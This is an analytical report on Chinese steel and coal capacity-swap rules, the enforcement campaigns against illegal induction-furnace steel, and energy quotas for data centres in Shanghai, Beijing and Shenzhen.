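The owner of a coal mine that closed under the 2016 programme could apparently sell the mine's capacity, whereas a steel furnace that closed under the programme could not be counted in a swap. The same tonne of coal capacity could therefore count towards the government's total of 810 Mt and also entitle another company to dig a new mine, so that total overstates the net reduction. But the rule also gave owners a reason to close mines and helped to pay for the closures. The NDRC told officials to make sure that income from capacity sales went first to resettling laid-off workers.

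A coal company could also earn credit by having a mine's approved capacity lowered while the mine kept operating, whereas a steelmaker had to dismantle the whole furnace to earn credit.

The NDRC used the system to replace small mines with large ones. In 2019 it stopped approving new mines below 1.2 Mt a year in Shanxi, Shaanxi and Inner Mongolia, below 0.6 Mt in Ningxia and below 0.3 Mt elsewhere. Opening the smallest permitted mine in Shanxi would take the capacity of at least 14 of the 90,000-tonne mines that the NDRC was closing in other regions. Coal credits therefore tended to move to the provinces with the best coal, which the NDRC encouraged. Steel had no equivalent region to move to, since a mill can import its ore and sell its steel from any good port.

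The NDRC planned a national platform on which mine owners could advertise and trade credits. It also ordered checks for fake credits and for mines that had sold their capacity but not closed on time.

### What firms planned and what they built

Shen and Myllyvirta collected the swap plans that provinces posted from 2017 to mid-2023. Firms planned to build 384 Mt of ironmaking capacity and retire 456 Mt, and to build 426 Mt of steelmaking capacity and retire 496 Mt. On paper, the plans cut each type of capacity by about 70 Mt.

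Their yearly figures also show whether the stricter ratios of 2021 had any effect:

| Plans posted | Retired | Built | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironmaking, 2017–2019 | 292 Mt | 241 Mt | 1.21:1 |
| Ironmaking, 2021 to mid-2023 | 146 Mt | 124 Mt | 1.18:1 |
| Steelmaking, 2017–2019 | 331 Mt | 268 Mt | 1.23:1 |
| Steelmaking, 2021 to mid-2023 | 137 Mt | 134 Mt | 1.02:1 |

The average ratios fell after MIIT raised the official ones, partly because electric furnaces made up 39% of new steelmaking capacity in the later period and many of them qualified for equal swaps. Firms could also use the lower ratios for mergers, and equal swaps for rebuilding a furnace at its old size. The drop in the steelmaking figure is probably exaggerated, because when several projects shared one old furnace, Shen and Myllyvirta counted all of its capacity in one year. Even so, the exceptions seem to have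 cancelled out most of the increase in the official ratios.

From 2017 to 2024, CREA counts approved plans for new capacity of about 400 Mt in blast furnaces, 318 Mt in converters and 128 Mt in electric furnaces. Approvals had slowed by 2024, when new blast furnace approvals totalled only 11 Mt, according to Steel Times International's *China must slash steelmaking capacity says report*.

S&P Global looked at furnaces that actually opened and closed, using data from companies and industry associations, and estimated that steelmaking capacity grew by a net 42 Mt in 2019 and 15 Mt in 2020. From the start of 2021 to August 2024, firms opened 153 Mt and closed 133 Mt. The total net increase was about 77 Mt in under six years, roughly half of what the government had officially removed from 2016 to 2018.

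The two counts cover slightly different furnaces, since a firm may take years to carry out a plan. But timing alone cannot easily explain why plans that promised a net cut were followed by a net increase. S&P Global's explanation is that the new plants were much more productive than the old ones, and that some of the old ones had stopped working long before 2019.

Estimates of China's steel capacity are also uncertain. People in the industry told S&P Global that total capacity was probably 1.25 to 1.3 billion tonnes in mid-2024, but that many mills could produce up to 150% of their design capacity by using more scrap and better technology. Rated capacity is therefore a poor measure of how much steel the industry can make.

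### How output rises when rated capacity falls

Suppose a firm has been running its old plant at a fraction *u* of rated capacity and will run the new plant at a fraction *v*. With a swap ratio of *r*, its output changes by a factor of

*v* / (*u* × *r*)

so output rises whenever *v*/*u* is greater than *r*. If the firm runs its new plant at exactly the rated capacity (*v* = 1), each 1 Mt that it retires has this effect:

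| Use of the old plant | Change in output at 1.25:1 | Change in output at 1.5:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.20 Mt | −0.33 Mt |
| 71%, the industry average in 2015 | +0.09 Mt | −0.04 Mt |
| 25% | +0.55 Mt | +0.42 Mt |
| Idle | +0.80 Mt | +0.67 Mt |

Firms prefer to give up the plant they use least, so the lower rows of the table matter most. A higher ratio helps if the old plant was running, but no ratio can keep output from rising if it was idle, so the only remedy is to refuse credit for idle plant.

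The calculation also assumes that ratings are accurate. If the new furnace in a 1.5:1 swap runs at 150% of its rating, it will produce as much as the old one did at full capacity. Some firms also cheated. SMM reports that some new blast furnaces were larger than the published plans stated, which the check before start-up should have caught.

Since 2020, weak demand has reduced steel output more than the swaps have. CREA's *Reclaiming credibility in China's steel industry* (2026) found that the industry's emissions fell in 2025 because demand fell, not because the industry moved to cleaner plant.

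According to Ling, the number of steel companies in Hebei fell from 123 in 2011 to 39 in 2024, and the ten largest now own 70% of the province's capacity. Hebei's steel output nevertheless kept rising until the government introduced stricter output limits in 2021. Like S&P Global, Ling attributes the rise to idle plant and more efficient furnaces, but he also blames errors in local capacity ratings, poor disclosure and light penalties.

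### Who gained from the trade

In principle, trade in capacity lets good firms grow and pays weak ones to leave. The owner of an old mill who can sell its capacity has less reason to fight closure, and the buyer pays instead of the state. The results partly fit this account. Private firms as a group were more profitable than state-owned ones in 2015. They were behind 69% of the new projects that Shen and Myllyvirta counted, though they made less than 60% of China's steel in 2018. Regional state-owned firms had 26% of the projects and central state-owned firms had 5%.

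But these figures include firms that replaced their own furnaces without buying capacity from others. Many firms would have modernised anyway, and the prices are mostly private, so it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from trade.

The drawbacks are easier to identify. Whoever owned a furnace on the 2016 list got the right to build for free, while a newcomer with a better process had to buy it from an existing producer, who might also be a competitor. MIIT still bases swaps on the list, and in its explanation of the 2026 measures it says this is for consistency with the capacity cuts. A fixed list prevents producers from gaining credit by building first and asking for recognition later, but it also makes the industry of 2016 the starting point for every later claim.

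The rules also gave firms reasons to keep disused plant. Under the 2017 measures, a furnace lost its value in a swap if the owner had dismantled the main equipment before officials confirmed the deal, so an owner still looking for a buyer was better off leaving an idle furnace standing. Firms could also hold approved plans for years without building. Xiao Bangguo, who directs a metallurgical planning institute, describes how firms split up quotas, moved them between projects and held them unused, according to China Policy's *new steel rules sunset capacity trading, push consolidation* (2026).

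Idle capacity would have been a problem even without trade, because a firm could use its own idle furnace as credit toward new capacity. Trade made the problem worse because owners with no plans to build could sell the credit from their idle furnaces to firms that did plan to build.

In Shen and Myllyvirta's count, about 99% of the new ironmaking capacity was blast furnaces, which use coal and can run for 40 years. The researchers estimate that reaching carbon neutrality by 2060 could force Chinese firms to retire nearly $100 billion of assets early, from the coal-based plant approved since 2020. He Jianhui, an analyst at the brokerage SDIC Essence Futures, told Bloomberg that the swaps had "actually led to growth" because mills often replaced outdated plants with bigger ones (quoted in AIST, *China Reconsiders Capacity Swap Program*, 2024).

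Swaps worked well for modernising an industry but mostly failed to shrink one, chiefly because MIIT counted rated capacity whether or not it was in use.

### What MIIT changed in 2026

MIIT's measures of 18 May 2026 deal with many of these faults. Caixin's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules as Profits Shrink* (2026) describes the measures as an attempt to close loopholes involving idle, split and repeatedly traded quotas.

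The most important change is that a firm earns no credit if, for two years in a row, it has used less than 25% of its capacity or run for fewer than 90 days a year. This will stop failed companies from selling their capacity, but it may not stop healthy ones from claiming credit for idle furnaces, because MIIT's wording applies the test to all the iron and steel furnaces of the firm or group together. A group with five equal furnaces, four running at 90% and one cold for years, uses 72% of its capacity and passes. It could then presumably retire the cold furnace for full credit.

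Separate firms can trade capacity until May 2028, two years after the measures took effect. After that, capacity can move from one firm to another only through a real merger, in which control and ownership change hands. A firm cannot qualify by splitting its works into subsidiaries and merging them again. If a group's iron and steel plants share a site, the buyer has to take both.

Steelmakers that merge also get a better ratio. A steelmaker that retires 2 Mt of old capacity from a company it has taken over can build 1.6 Mt at 1.25:1, compared with 1.33 Mt at the standard ratio. Liu Ru, an analyst at Mysteel quoted by China Policy, expects large state-owned groups to use the new terms to absorb private mills cheaply. Small owners can sell their capacity before 2028, use it themselves or eventually join a larger group. If many sell at once, prices could fall, and some of the gains from the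 old system would go to the buyers.

Several kinds of project can still replace capacity one for one:

- electric furnaces that replace other electric furnaces, or that replace converters if the firm also gives up the matching blast furnaces and their credit;
- electric furnaces for certain high-grade special steels;
- hydrogen-based and other ironmaking that emits at least 60% less carbon than a blast furnace;
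- any furnace that the owner rebuilds on the same site with the same type and size;
- projects in Qinghai and Tibet.

For three years, ironmaking that cuts carbon by at least 30% also gets a ratio of 1.25:1.

The exception for rebuilding may prove the largest. A firm that replaces two medium-sized blast furnaces with one big one loses a third of its rated capacity, but it loses nothing if it rebuilds both as they were. The stricter ratio therefore gives owners a reason to keep their existing furnaces, which would limit growth but also slow the closures that MIIT wants.

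Few firms rushed to use the new rules. In nearly a month after they took effect, provinces announced only one plan, according to CREA, for a project in Shandong that had already gone through public consultation before the 2024 suspension. Work on an electric furnace in Yunnan had begun in March, but there was little other construction. The main reason is probably that profits were low and demand was falling. The larger steelmakers earned only 1.46 yuan on every 100 yuan of sales in the first quarter of 2026, according to Caixin.

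Many firms can also still carry out older plans, because MIIT lets a plan confirmed before the 2024 suspension go ahead at its original ratio if the firm starts building by May 2028. This applies to any part still waiting from the 201 Mt of new steelmaking capacity that S&P Global counted when the suspension began. Firms had planned to open that capacity by the end of 2026, though people in the industry doubted that they would build it all.

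## Inspections and the campaign against unregistered steelmaking

Closure quotas and swap rules depended on local governments to report which furnaces existed and which had closed. Those governments collected tax from the mills and worried about jobs, so they had reason to overlook furnaces that the central government didn't know about. In 2016 and 2017 the central government tried to bypass local officials, first with nationwide inspections and then with a campaign against induction-furnace steel, most of which was missing from official figures.

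### The joint inspections of 2016

In 2016 several ministries began jointly inspecting steelmakers and coal mines under existing rules on pollution, safety, energy use and product quality. Inspectors needed to show only that a plant broke one of these rules, not that it was surplus.

Beijing set the standards and deadlines, but local agencies did much of the checking. Under the NDRC's plan for energy checks at coal mines, each company first reported its energy use for 2014 and 2015. Local inspectors then visited and compared its energy use per tonne with the national limit. They could take measurements and examine the company's records, and they had to finish by the end of June. A mine or steel plant that failed had at most nine months to improve or close, according to the South China Morning Post's *China orders checks on energy use*.

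By late September, officials had inspected more than 1,000 steelmakers and more than 4,600 mines, as Reuters reported in *China Punishes Coal, Steel Companies For Violating Pollution, Safety Rules* (2016). They closed two steel firms, stopped production at 29 and reduced it at 23. They revoked the safety permits of 28 mines and ordered another 286 to stop work. These penalties affected about 5% of the inspected steelmakers and 7% of the inspected mines.

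The transcript of an October press briefing, the NDRC's *“双11”电子商务信用建设及钢铁煤炭行业化解过剩产能进展有关情况新闻发布会实录* (2016), gives more detail on what the inspectors found:

| Subject | Steel | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 183 firms broke the law | |
| Energy use | 59 firms failed the standard or could not prove they met it | 26 firms failed the standard |
| Safety | 20 firms had to remove hazards | 28 mines lost permits and 286 stopped work |
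| Product quality | 151 cases of illegal steel | |
| Outdated plant | | 72 mines were due to close |

Only three of the 151 illegal steel cases involved induction furnaces. Xu Kunlin, a deputy secretary-general of the NDRC, told the briefing that new illegal capacity had basically stopped appearing and that all illegal building work had halted. Within two months, central investigators had found dozens of illegal steelmakers in a single province.

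Under the NDRC's plan for verifying closures, each province had to confirm that firms had dismantled their furnaces or sealed their mine shafts. Ten central teams of ministry staff, industry experts, seconded local officials and journalists would then re-check about 30% of each province's cuts. They would choose most sites at random and add any that had drawn complaints.

A sample of that size is good at exposing false closures. If a province had faked 5 of 20 closures, a random check of 6 would catch at least one fake about 87% of the time. But the check only covers plant that a province has reported, so it could not find a furnace that was never listed.

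### Huada and Anfeng

In November 2016 the State Council sent investigators from ten ministries to Jiangsu and Hebei, two of the largest steel provinces. Argus Media's *China intensifies clampdown on steel capacity* (2016) reports that the government had already announced meeting its steel target for the year but was still worried about illegal plants. The State Council's *Severe punishment awaits cheaters in cutting overcapacity* (2016) names two main forms of cheating. Some officials ignored instructions or did not carry out the cuts properly, and others reported operations that had already shut down as cuts. These operations were presumably plants that had closed before the programme began, since closing idle furnaces did count towards the targets.

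Huada, a small steelmaker in the northern Jiangsu city of Xinyi, had illegally produced up to 175,000 tonnes of low-quality steel, according to the State Council's *Two steel producers punished for violating capacity cut rules* (2016). Local authorities demolished its production lines after the case became public in July. Investigators then looked at the rest of the province and found 63 more illegal firms with a combined capacity of 12.33 Mt, more than a quarter of the 45 Mt that China was supposed to cut that year.

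Anfeng, a steelmaker in Hebei, was running ironmaking and steelmaking facilities it had built without permission. The State Council found that Hebei's government had neglected its duties and failed to file a required report. Soo reports in *Vice governors take rap for steel industry overcapacity* that Anfeng had to dismantle its blast furnaces below 1,000 cubic metres and its converters below 100 tonnes.

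Jiangsu's vice-governor, Ma Qiulin, received a demerit, and Hebei's, Zhang Jiehui, received a warning. The government also held 111 other officials accountable in Jiangsu. The number in Hebei was 20 according to the State Council's summary and 27 according to Soo. Wang (2016), in *2 deputy governors guilty of capacity violations*, calls these the first punishments of provincial-level officials over the capacity cuts, and the most severe.

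Warnings and demerits are the two mildest formal penalties for Chinese civil servants, though either temporarily blocks promotion. The penalties probably had more effect on other provinces than on the officials punished. Vice-governors had previously been able to keep an illegal mill's jobs and tax revenue at little personal risk, but now even a mill that made a tiny fraction of China's steel could damage a provincial leader's career.

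### The deadline of June 2017

An induction furnace heats metal with a magnetic field. Foundries use these furnaces lawfully, but an operator who melts mixed scrap in one has little control over the steel's composition. This steel, known in Chinese as *ditiaogang*, was often made into reinforcing bars for buildings.

The government had listed this steel as outdated in 1999, and its policies had targeted the furnaces since 2002. Operators had found ways around every measure. According to Tan, the larger ones enlarged their furnaces to stay above the size limits for closure, and installed refining and rolling equipment that they never used, to impress inspectors. Smaller operators dismantled their furnaces before inspections and rebuilt them afterwards. They avoided invoices, employed few permanent staff, sold locally and allegedly attached forged labels from well-known mills.

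The campaign that began in late 2016 put pressure on officials and suppliers as well as on the operators. Tan (2017), in *Timeline*, dates the main steps:

- **1 December 2016:** Jiangsu sent out inspection teams with orders to have induction furnaces dismantled. Shandong, Sichuan and Hebei soon began similar searches.
- **10 January 2017:** The chairman of the China Iron and Steel Association announced that the central government wanted all such steelmaking gone by 30 June.
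- **13 January:** MIIT barred scrap processors from selling to induction-furnace steelmakers.
- **15 February:** The NDRC and four other agencies repeated the deadline, and banks could no longer lend to the firms concerned.
- **23 February:** The association published a short list of permitted uses for induction furnaces, including casting and the making of stainless steel.

The central government also made it safer for local officials to report illegal mills than to protect them. In the *Supplementary notice on resolutely restricting illegal new production capacity* (2016), the NDRC and five other agencies ordered every province to check all its steel and coal firms. By 20 January, each province had to name every firm that had added capacity illegally, made induction-furnace steel or restarted closed plants, and say how and when it would deal with them. If a tip-off or a news report later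 exposed a firm that officials had concealed or failed to look for, those officials would be liable.

The cut in supplies helped because even a hidden furnace needs tonnes of scrap every day. Large operators also began to give in. Tan reports that Hongtai Steel in Jiangsu let officials seal ten furnaces with a capacity of 2 Mt a year and promised never to run them again.

By the deadline, the government reported that it had closed about 140 Mt of induction-furnace capacity. This was in addition to the closures under the official steel programme, which took three years to remove a similar amount. SMM, a Chinese metals information company, puts the induction-furnace figure at 115 Mt. According to Tan, estimates before the campaign ranged from 80 to 120 Mt. The official figure may be higher because inspectors found plants that nobody in the market had known about. Provinces also had a reason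 to list every furnace they could find, including ones that no longer worked.

### Steel that was missing from the statistics

SMM's *China Crude Steel Daily Output Hits New Record in June* (2017) reports that China's recorded steel output reached 73.23 Mt in June 2017, the month of the deadline, and that daily output set a record. Builders who had lost their illegal suppliers were buying from registered mills, whose output statisticians counted.

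Demand figures show the same effect. The World Steel Association expected recorded Chinese steel demand to rise by 12.4% in 2017, to 765.7 Mt, but put underlying growth at only 3%, according to Recycling Today (2017). The two growth rates give a rough estimate of the hidden steel:

- Recorded demand in 2016 was 765.7 / 1.124 = 681 Mt.
- If demand really grew by 3%, true demand in 2016 was 765.7 / 1.03 = 743 Mt.
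- The difference, about 62 Mt, is steel that people used in 2016 but the statistics missed.

Unregistered steelmaking can also be estimated from the scrap it used. POSRI, a South Korean steel research institute, reports that official figures put China's scrap use in 2016 at 100.1 Mt, of which steelmaking took 90.1 Mt. It estimates that induction furnaces used about another 70 Mt. In *Statistical anomaly explains China's soaring scrap usage*, the Bureau of International Recycling (BIR), a trade body, puts this hidden use at about 60 Mt.

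Recorded scrap use rose by 64% in 2017, according to AIST's *Previously Unreported Data Accounts for China's Scrap Use Increase* (2018). That is about 58 Mt more than the 90.1 Mt steelmakers had previously used. The trade body first thought that government policy had made mills add more scrap to their converters. It later concluded that most of the scrap had already been in use in unregistered furnaces and had moved to registered ones.

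If a furnace loses 5% to 10% of the scrap it melts, the estimates compare as follows:

| Basis of the estimate, for 2016 | Hidden scrap | Hidden steel |
|---|---|---|
| Market estimates before the ban (Tan) | | 30–50 Mt |
| Scrap use (BIR) | 60 Mt | 54–57 Mt |
| Scrap use (POSRI) | 70 Mt | 63–67 Mt |
| Gap between recorded and underlying demand growth | | about 62 Mt |

The last three estimates are close together, but they aren't fully independent. BIR reached its figure while trying to explain the jump in recorded scrap use, so that jump can't also serve as a separate check. Lu, in *Induction furnaces closures limited upside for hot metal production*, forecast a scrap surplus of only 21 Mt for other furnaces to absorb. The estimate of 88 Mt of hidden steel for 2015 is higher than any figure in the table.

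About 60 Mt seems a reasonable middle estimate of induction furnace output in 2016. China's recorded steel output that year was 808 Mt, so induction furnaces would have made about 7% of the country's steel while using less than half of the 140 Mt of capacity that officials later closed.

The same figure explains most of the rise in recorded output to 871 Mt in 2017. If the illegal mills still made 15 Mt in 2017 before they closed, total output rose by 2%, from 868 to 886 Mt, compared with 8% in the official figures. The 2% increase is close to SMM's estimate that steel consumption grew by 2.1%.

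Registered mills benefited most from the ban, which removed competitors that had avoided tax, social insurance and pollution controls. Prices also rose. By late February 2017, the price of reinforcing bar in Beijing had risen 32% to 3,940 yuan a tonne, according to Tan, although some people in the market blamed speculation in steel futures.

Some firms that had just lost induction furnaces tried to return to steelmaking legally. By June 2017, private steelmakers, including some of these firms, had ordered new electric arc furnaces with a capacity of 30 to 40 Mt a year, Kallanish reported in *Chinese newly-added EAF capacity faces difficult initiation*. It was unclear how much steel the new furnaces would be allowed to make. Illegal furnaces earned no credit under the swap rules in force from January 2018, so an owner with nothing else to retire had to buy capacity from another firm.

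### Relapse, and the risk to lawful plants

The campaign succeeded in about seven months, after fifteen years of ordinary rules had failed. Du Hui, an analyst at Zhongtai Securities, said that closing these furnaces had become a political task for the first time, according to China Policy's *resurgence of substandard steel* (2017). The threat to officials and the bans on scrap and loans all began within a few weeks of each other, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed. But earlier rules had already made the steel illegal, so the added pressure must explain most of the difference.

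Illegal steelmaking remained profitable after the deadline, and higher steel prices probably made it more so. China Policy reports that illegal production resumed within about two weeks. A factory director in Tangshan said that an operator could earn 100,000 to 500,000 yuan a day from one medium-frequency furnace. At the lower figure, an operator who stayed hidden for a month would make 3 million yuan. Some operators worked in remote villages and others inside the grounds of legitimate steelworks. State Council inspectors found illegal production that July, and Premier Li Keqiang responded with a new threat to punish "authorities with weak supervision".

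Fast campaigns can also penalize lawful plants. The provinces had to submit their lists of offenders by 20 January, but the steel association did not publish its list of permitted furnace uses until 23 February. During that month, an official who was unsure about a foundry risked more by leaving it off the list of offenders than by including it. It is not known how many lawful foundries closed as a result.

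Broad pollution orders had a similar effect. In early 2017, officials planned to make steel cities in Hebei halve winter production, according to Unearthed's *China promises fresh steel crackdown as production surge linked to smog crisis* (2017). Such a cut applies to clean, registered mills as well as dirty ones. In its *2018年钢铁化解过剩产能工作要点* (2018), the NDRC told provinces not to spread closures evenly or treat every plant alike, which suggests some provinces had been doing so.

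### Supervision after the campaign

MIIT already kept a register of steelmakers that met its standards. In December 2018 it announced that it would remove 11 firms for breaking environmental and safety rules and threatened to remove another 17. Caixin Global's *Government Effectively Shuts Down Rule-Breaking Steelmakers* (2018) describes removal as closure in practice. A regulator can use such a register to punish individual firms for specific offences and to give others time to improve, but not to act against mills that never registered.

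A case in Ningxia shows how easily ordinary supervision could fail. In August 2017, a county industry bureau registered a project by Shengyan, a maker of ferroalloys, which are iron alloys that steelmakers use as additives. Shengyan planned to produce manganese-rich slag, then process the leftover iron in what it called a purification furnace. The furnace was a steelmaking converter, and the "by-product" was steel. Ten days after the registration, the company began building without a capacity swap or the environmental, safety and energy approvals it needed.

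Local officials noticed nothing wrong for eight months, according to the central government's notice on the case. On 12 April 2018 the regional government received a tip-off, and a week later the county stopped the work. By then Shengyan had spent 199 million yuan, about 13% of the planned investment, but had made no steel. Even after the tip-off, officials at every level in Ningxia argued that the project deserved special treatment because it recycled waste and used new technology.

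The notice warned that this was becoming typical. Firms now seldom dared to build illegal blast furnaces openly, but some were adding steelmaking to foundries, ferroalloy works, machinery plants and shipyards. Companies had learned from the 2017 campaign what inspectors looked for, and a furnace labelled as something else was harder to recognise.

The central government therefore looked for information that did not pass through local officials. In its 2019 work plan, the NDRC called for satellite images and infrared sensors to monitor construction and production at steelworks. It also worked with the two national grid companies to track steel firms' electricity use, and had the steel association run a platform for tip-offs. These methods suit steel because a working furnace gives off a lot of heat and an electric one draws a lot of power. They work less well inside a large registered steelworks,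 where an extra furnace adds only a small share of the total heat and power.

The NDRC also ordered a check that everything closed from 2016 to 2018 had stayed closed. In 2020 the NDRC and five other agencies repeated the order and planned spot checks of new steel projects and capacity swaps. They would choose which provinces to check using a survey of capacity and output, the provinces' own reports and tip-offs from the public.

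In April 2021 the NDRC and MIIT announced another nationwide review of the steel closures, alongside that year's limit on output. Provinces checked their own plants before central teams visited. The ministries don't appear to have published a national count of the violations they found, so it is hard to know how much illegal capacity had survived or returned.

In February 2020, Inner Mongolia began a campaign aimed mainly at corruption in its coal industry. It investigated the industry's dealings over the previous 20 years, including how mines had obtained their approvals and coal reserves. An inquiry that goes back that far can reach officials who have since changed jobs, which yearly inspections rarely do. But it also gives current officials a reason to delay lawful approvals, and mine operators a reason to stop producing above their rated capacity. Both responses probably made coal scarcer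 before the power shortages of 2021. When the National Energy Administration checked mines for overproduction in 2025, it used a narrower test based on each mine's recent output.

Under the 2017 ban, stainless steelmakers could still lawfully use induction furnaces to melt alloys, and some firms used this exemption to make steel in them. The NDRC's 2020 plan gave provinces until the end of that year to stop the misuse of such furnaces for stainless and tool steel. MIIT was still concerned about the problem in 2026. Its new swap rules require the number and size of a stainless steelmaker's induction furnaces to match the needs of its main furnaces, so that it can't add steelmaking capacity by claiming the furnaces are for melting alloys.

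The 2026 rules also require each province to check every year whether firms have carried out their swap plans and to report the results to MIIT. The first full year of these checks had not ended by December 2026. The checks should catch an owner who promised to dismantle a furnace and didn't. They are less likely to expose a project like Shengyan's, because it had no swap plan and the officials responsible for finding it had registered it themselves.

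## Energy quotas for data centres

In October 2018 Shanghai's government published a plan that let data centres in the city add at most 60,000 server racks by the end of 2020. 李 and 赵 (2019) trace the limit to that plan in *上海首批用能指标公布，5G 与云计算催化 IDC 发展*, a note for the brokerage Caitong Securities, and the city's infrastructure plan of December 2021 confirms the figure. A company that wanted to add some of those racks first had to win an energy quota from the city.

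### Why a data centre needs a quota

Shanghai measures the size of data centres in standard racks, which are cabinets of servers whose computing equipment draws 6 kilowatts each. A centre with 3,000 standard racks therefore needs 18 megawatts (MW) for computing, plus more for cooling, power supply and lighting. Officials measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1, and a site that draws 23.4 MW in total to run 18 MW of computing equipment has a PUE of 1.3.

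A load of that size has to pass the energy-saving review, like a new factory, and it counts towards the local energy targets. Shanghai's 60,000 racks would use about 4.1 terawatt-hours a year at full power with a PUE of 1.3. That is 0.5 Mtce if counted by the heat content of the electricity, or about 1.25 Mtce if counted by the coal a typical power station burns to produce it. The State Council had allowed Shanghai to increase its yearly energy use by 9.7 Mtce between 2015 and 2020, so the racks could have taken 5% to 13% of the increase.

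The central government came to treat data centres much like heavy industry. In 2021 the NDRC and four other agencies put them in the same efficiency programme as steel, aluminium and cement, Economic Daily reported. More than 30% of capacity in these industries was to reach a "benchmark" level of efficiency by 2025.

### Who won Shanghai's racks

Shanghai's economic commission awarded the racks in batches:

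| Awarded | Projects | Standard racks | Deadline to start operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 6 | 25,075 | End of 2020, later moved to March 2021 |
| June 2020 | 12 | at most about 35,000, the rest of the limit | September 2021, as reset that January |
| July 2021 | 10 | 30,000 | Two years |
| May 2023 | 16 | 55,350 | Two years |

For the first batch, the commission ranked applicants by score and required them to bid jointly with their future customers. 秦 and 何 (2019), in *TMT周报*, report that China Telecom, GDS (a data-centre operator) and Baosight (a software company in the Baosteel group) each won 5,000 racks. The losers included a company with local state backing and the second-largest firm in the market, so neither connections nor size guaranteed a successful bid.

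The rules for 2021 are the most detailed. A project had to meet these conditions, which the economic commission and the city's planning commission set that April:

- a PUE below 1.3 for a new site, or below 1.4 for a conversion;
- at least 200,000 yuan of revenue and 10,000 yuan of tax a year for each kilowatt;
- at least 20 billion yuan of investment per square kilometre, and 1 million yuan of tax a year per *mu* of land (a fifteenth of a hectare).

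An 18 MW project therefore had to promise revenue of 3.6 billion yuan a year. Applicants could count the revenue of the businesses their servers supported, which probably helped internet companies with large sales. A firm that only rented out space had to make the promise jointly with its customers. To stop companies from using each other's figures, the economic commission barred applicants from supplying contracts or revenue promises to any other project in the same batch.

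Each district government could first nominate two projects, in order of preference, and the city favoured districts whose earlier winners were building on schedule. Outside experts then scored the proposals on location, purpose, technical design, energy use and customers. The commission gave out quotas in order of rank until it had allocated all the available energy.

The July 2021 list of winners had ten projects, including ones for Alibaba, Tencent and Baosight. Each got 3,000 racks and 18 MW, although applicants could ask for up to 30 MW. So the scores decided who got a quota but apparently not how large it was. Three of the ten were in Lingang, a development zone the city wanted to promote, even though its management committee had only two nominations. Lingang overlaps with ordinary districts, so one of those districts may have nominated the third project.

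Shanghai tried to prevent the hoarding and resale that troubled the steel swaps. An operator that won a quota had four months to apply for its energy-saving review and prepare to build, six months to start construction and two years to open. The city could take the quota back if the operator missed a deadline. For five years after opening, the operator could not change the project's owner, address or shareholding. The city also banned speculation in quotas and the transfer of a closed factory's energy quota to a data centre.

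The commission did not hold projects strictly to their deadlines. In January 2021, after the first six should have opened, it gave them three more months because of the pandemic. Some of the 18 projects approved by then had not even applied for their energy-saving review.

### From a city limit to district accounts

After 2021 the city loosened its control of the total number of racks. Shanghai's economic commission (2022) still promised to keep the number to the minimum necessary, but planned for about 280,000 by 2025. The city's infrastructure plan had recorded just over 110,000, in 103 data centres.

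The new policy also made district governments responsible for data centres' energy use by counting it in their energy assessments, unless the central government had listed a project's energy separately or the city had classed the project as a major facility. When the commission invited proposals for the next round, it told districts to hold firmly to their energy-intensity targets and manage total consumption flexibly. Each district had to promise in writing to absorb the energy use of the projects it supported.

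Under a city quota, a district that won a data centre got the investment and tax revenue, while the city had to find the energy. After the change, the district had to weigh the centre against other uses of the same energy. Districts still wanted data centres. The May 2023 list had 16 projects totalling 332 MW, with almost as many racks in one round as the original limit had allowed in about two years. China's three big telecom operators and the insurer PICC were on the list.

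At least two winners from 2021, Alibaba Cloud and the Lingang computing company, won again in 2023. The 2022 policy excluded firms with a data centre still waiting to pass its final energy check. Either these companies had finished their first projects within about 18 months, or the city made exceptions.

### Beijing and Shenzhen

Beijing was stricter about location. In 2018 the city banned new and expanded data centres in its central districts and required a PUE of no more than 1.4 elsewhere, according to a December 2020 Xinhua review of the industry. By 2021 the limit for new and refitted sites was 1.3.

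Beijing also put pressure on existing sites, according to the industry analysis firm 451 Research (2021). A data centre with a PUE between 1.4 and 1.8 would pay an extra 0.20 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and one above 1.8 an extra 0.50 yuan. For a site with 10 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.5, the surcharge comes to about 26 million yuan a year, which gives the operator a good reason to improve the cooling.

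An operator that voluntarily closed a data centre could transfer half of that centre's power quota to a new centre of its own. This is in effect a capacity swap at 2:1, but the operator loses less than half of its computing load. For example, an old site that used 10 MW with a PUE of 2 delivered 5 MW to its servers. The new site gets 5 MW and, with a PUE of 1.3, delivers 3.8 MW, a loss of 23%.

Shenzhen set energy support for data centres on a sliding scale based on their PUE. From April 2019, Xinhua reports, a data centre with a PUE above 1.4 got no support, while one below 1.25 could get support for 40% or more of its consumption. The developer presumably had to find the rest by saving or replacing energy elsewhere. Unlike Shanghai's single threshold, a sliding scale gives operators a reason to keep improving after they pass the minimum.

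### What the rules measure

All three cities judged data centres mainly by electricity and PUE, and Shanghai counted racks as well. PUE is easy to calculate from two meters, but it covers only the overhead. A company that replaces its servers with ones that do ten times as much work on the same power keeps the same PUE.

PUE can get worse when a data centre saves energy. A site where computing uses 10 MW and everything else uses 3 MW has a PUE of 1.3. If the operator switches off idle servers that draw 2 MW, but cooling and other overhead falls by only 0.4 MW, the site then uses 10.6 MW. That is 18% less than before, yet its PUE has risen to 1.325, above Shanghai's limit.

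People in the industry raised related objections when Shanghai announced the limit. Verghese Jacob, a data-centre consultant, told the trade publication DCD that whether a data centre can reach a PUE of 1.3 depends heavily on the climate and on how fully its servers are used. He supported the target but wanted exemptions for places where operators could not reach it. Leo Chen of the operator AirTrunk pointed out that efficient cooling is expensive to build, so a site with a worse PUE may cost its customers less.

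Racks are also a rough unit, because their power varies. A planned data centre in Ningxia, described in Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, would have about 50,000 racks and 1,000 MW of computing equipment. That is about 20 kW per rack, more than three times Shanghai's standard. Shanghai avoided this problem by fixing the power of a standard rack, so its limit on racks is in effect a limit on electricity.

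Shanghai's officials knew they were not measuring computation. In the 2022 policy they defined "computational efficiency" as 32-bit operations per second per watt, but promised only to explore using it as an indicator. They also set a citywide goal of 14,000 petaflops (14 billion billion operations per second) by 2025. Spread over 280,000 racks, this is 50 trillion operations per second per rack, roughly what a single H100 chip can do at that precision. A rack full of these chips would do far more, but would use much more than 6 kilowatts.

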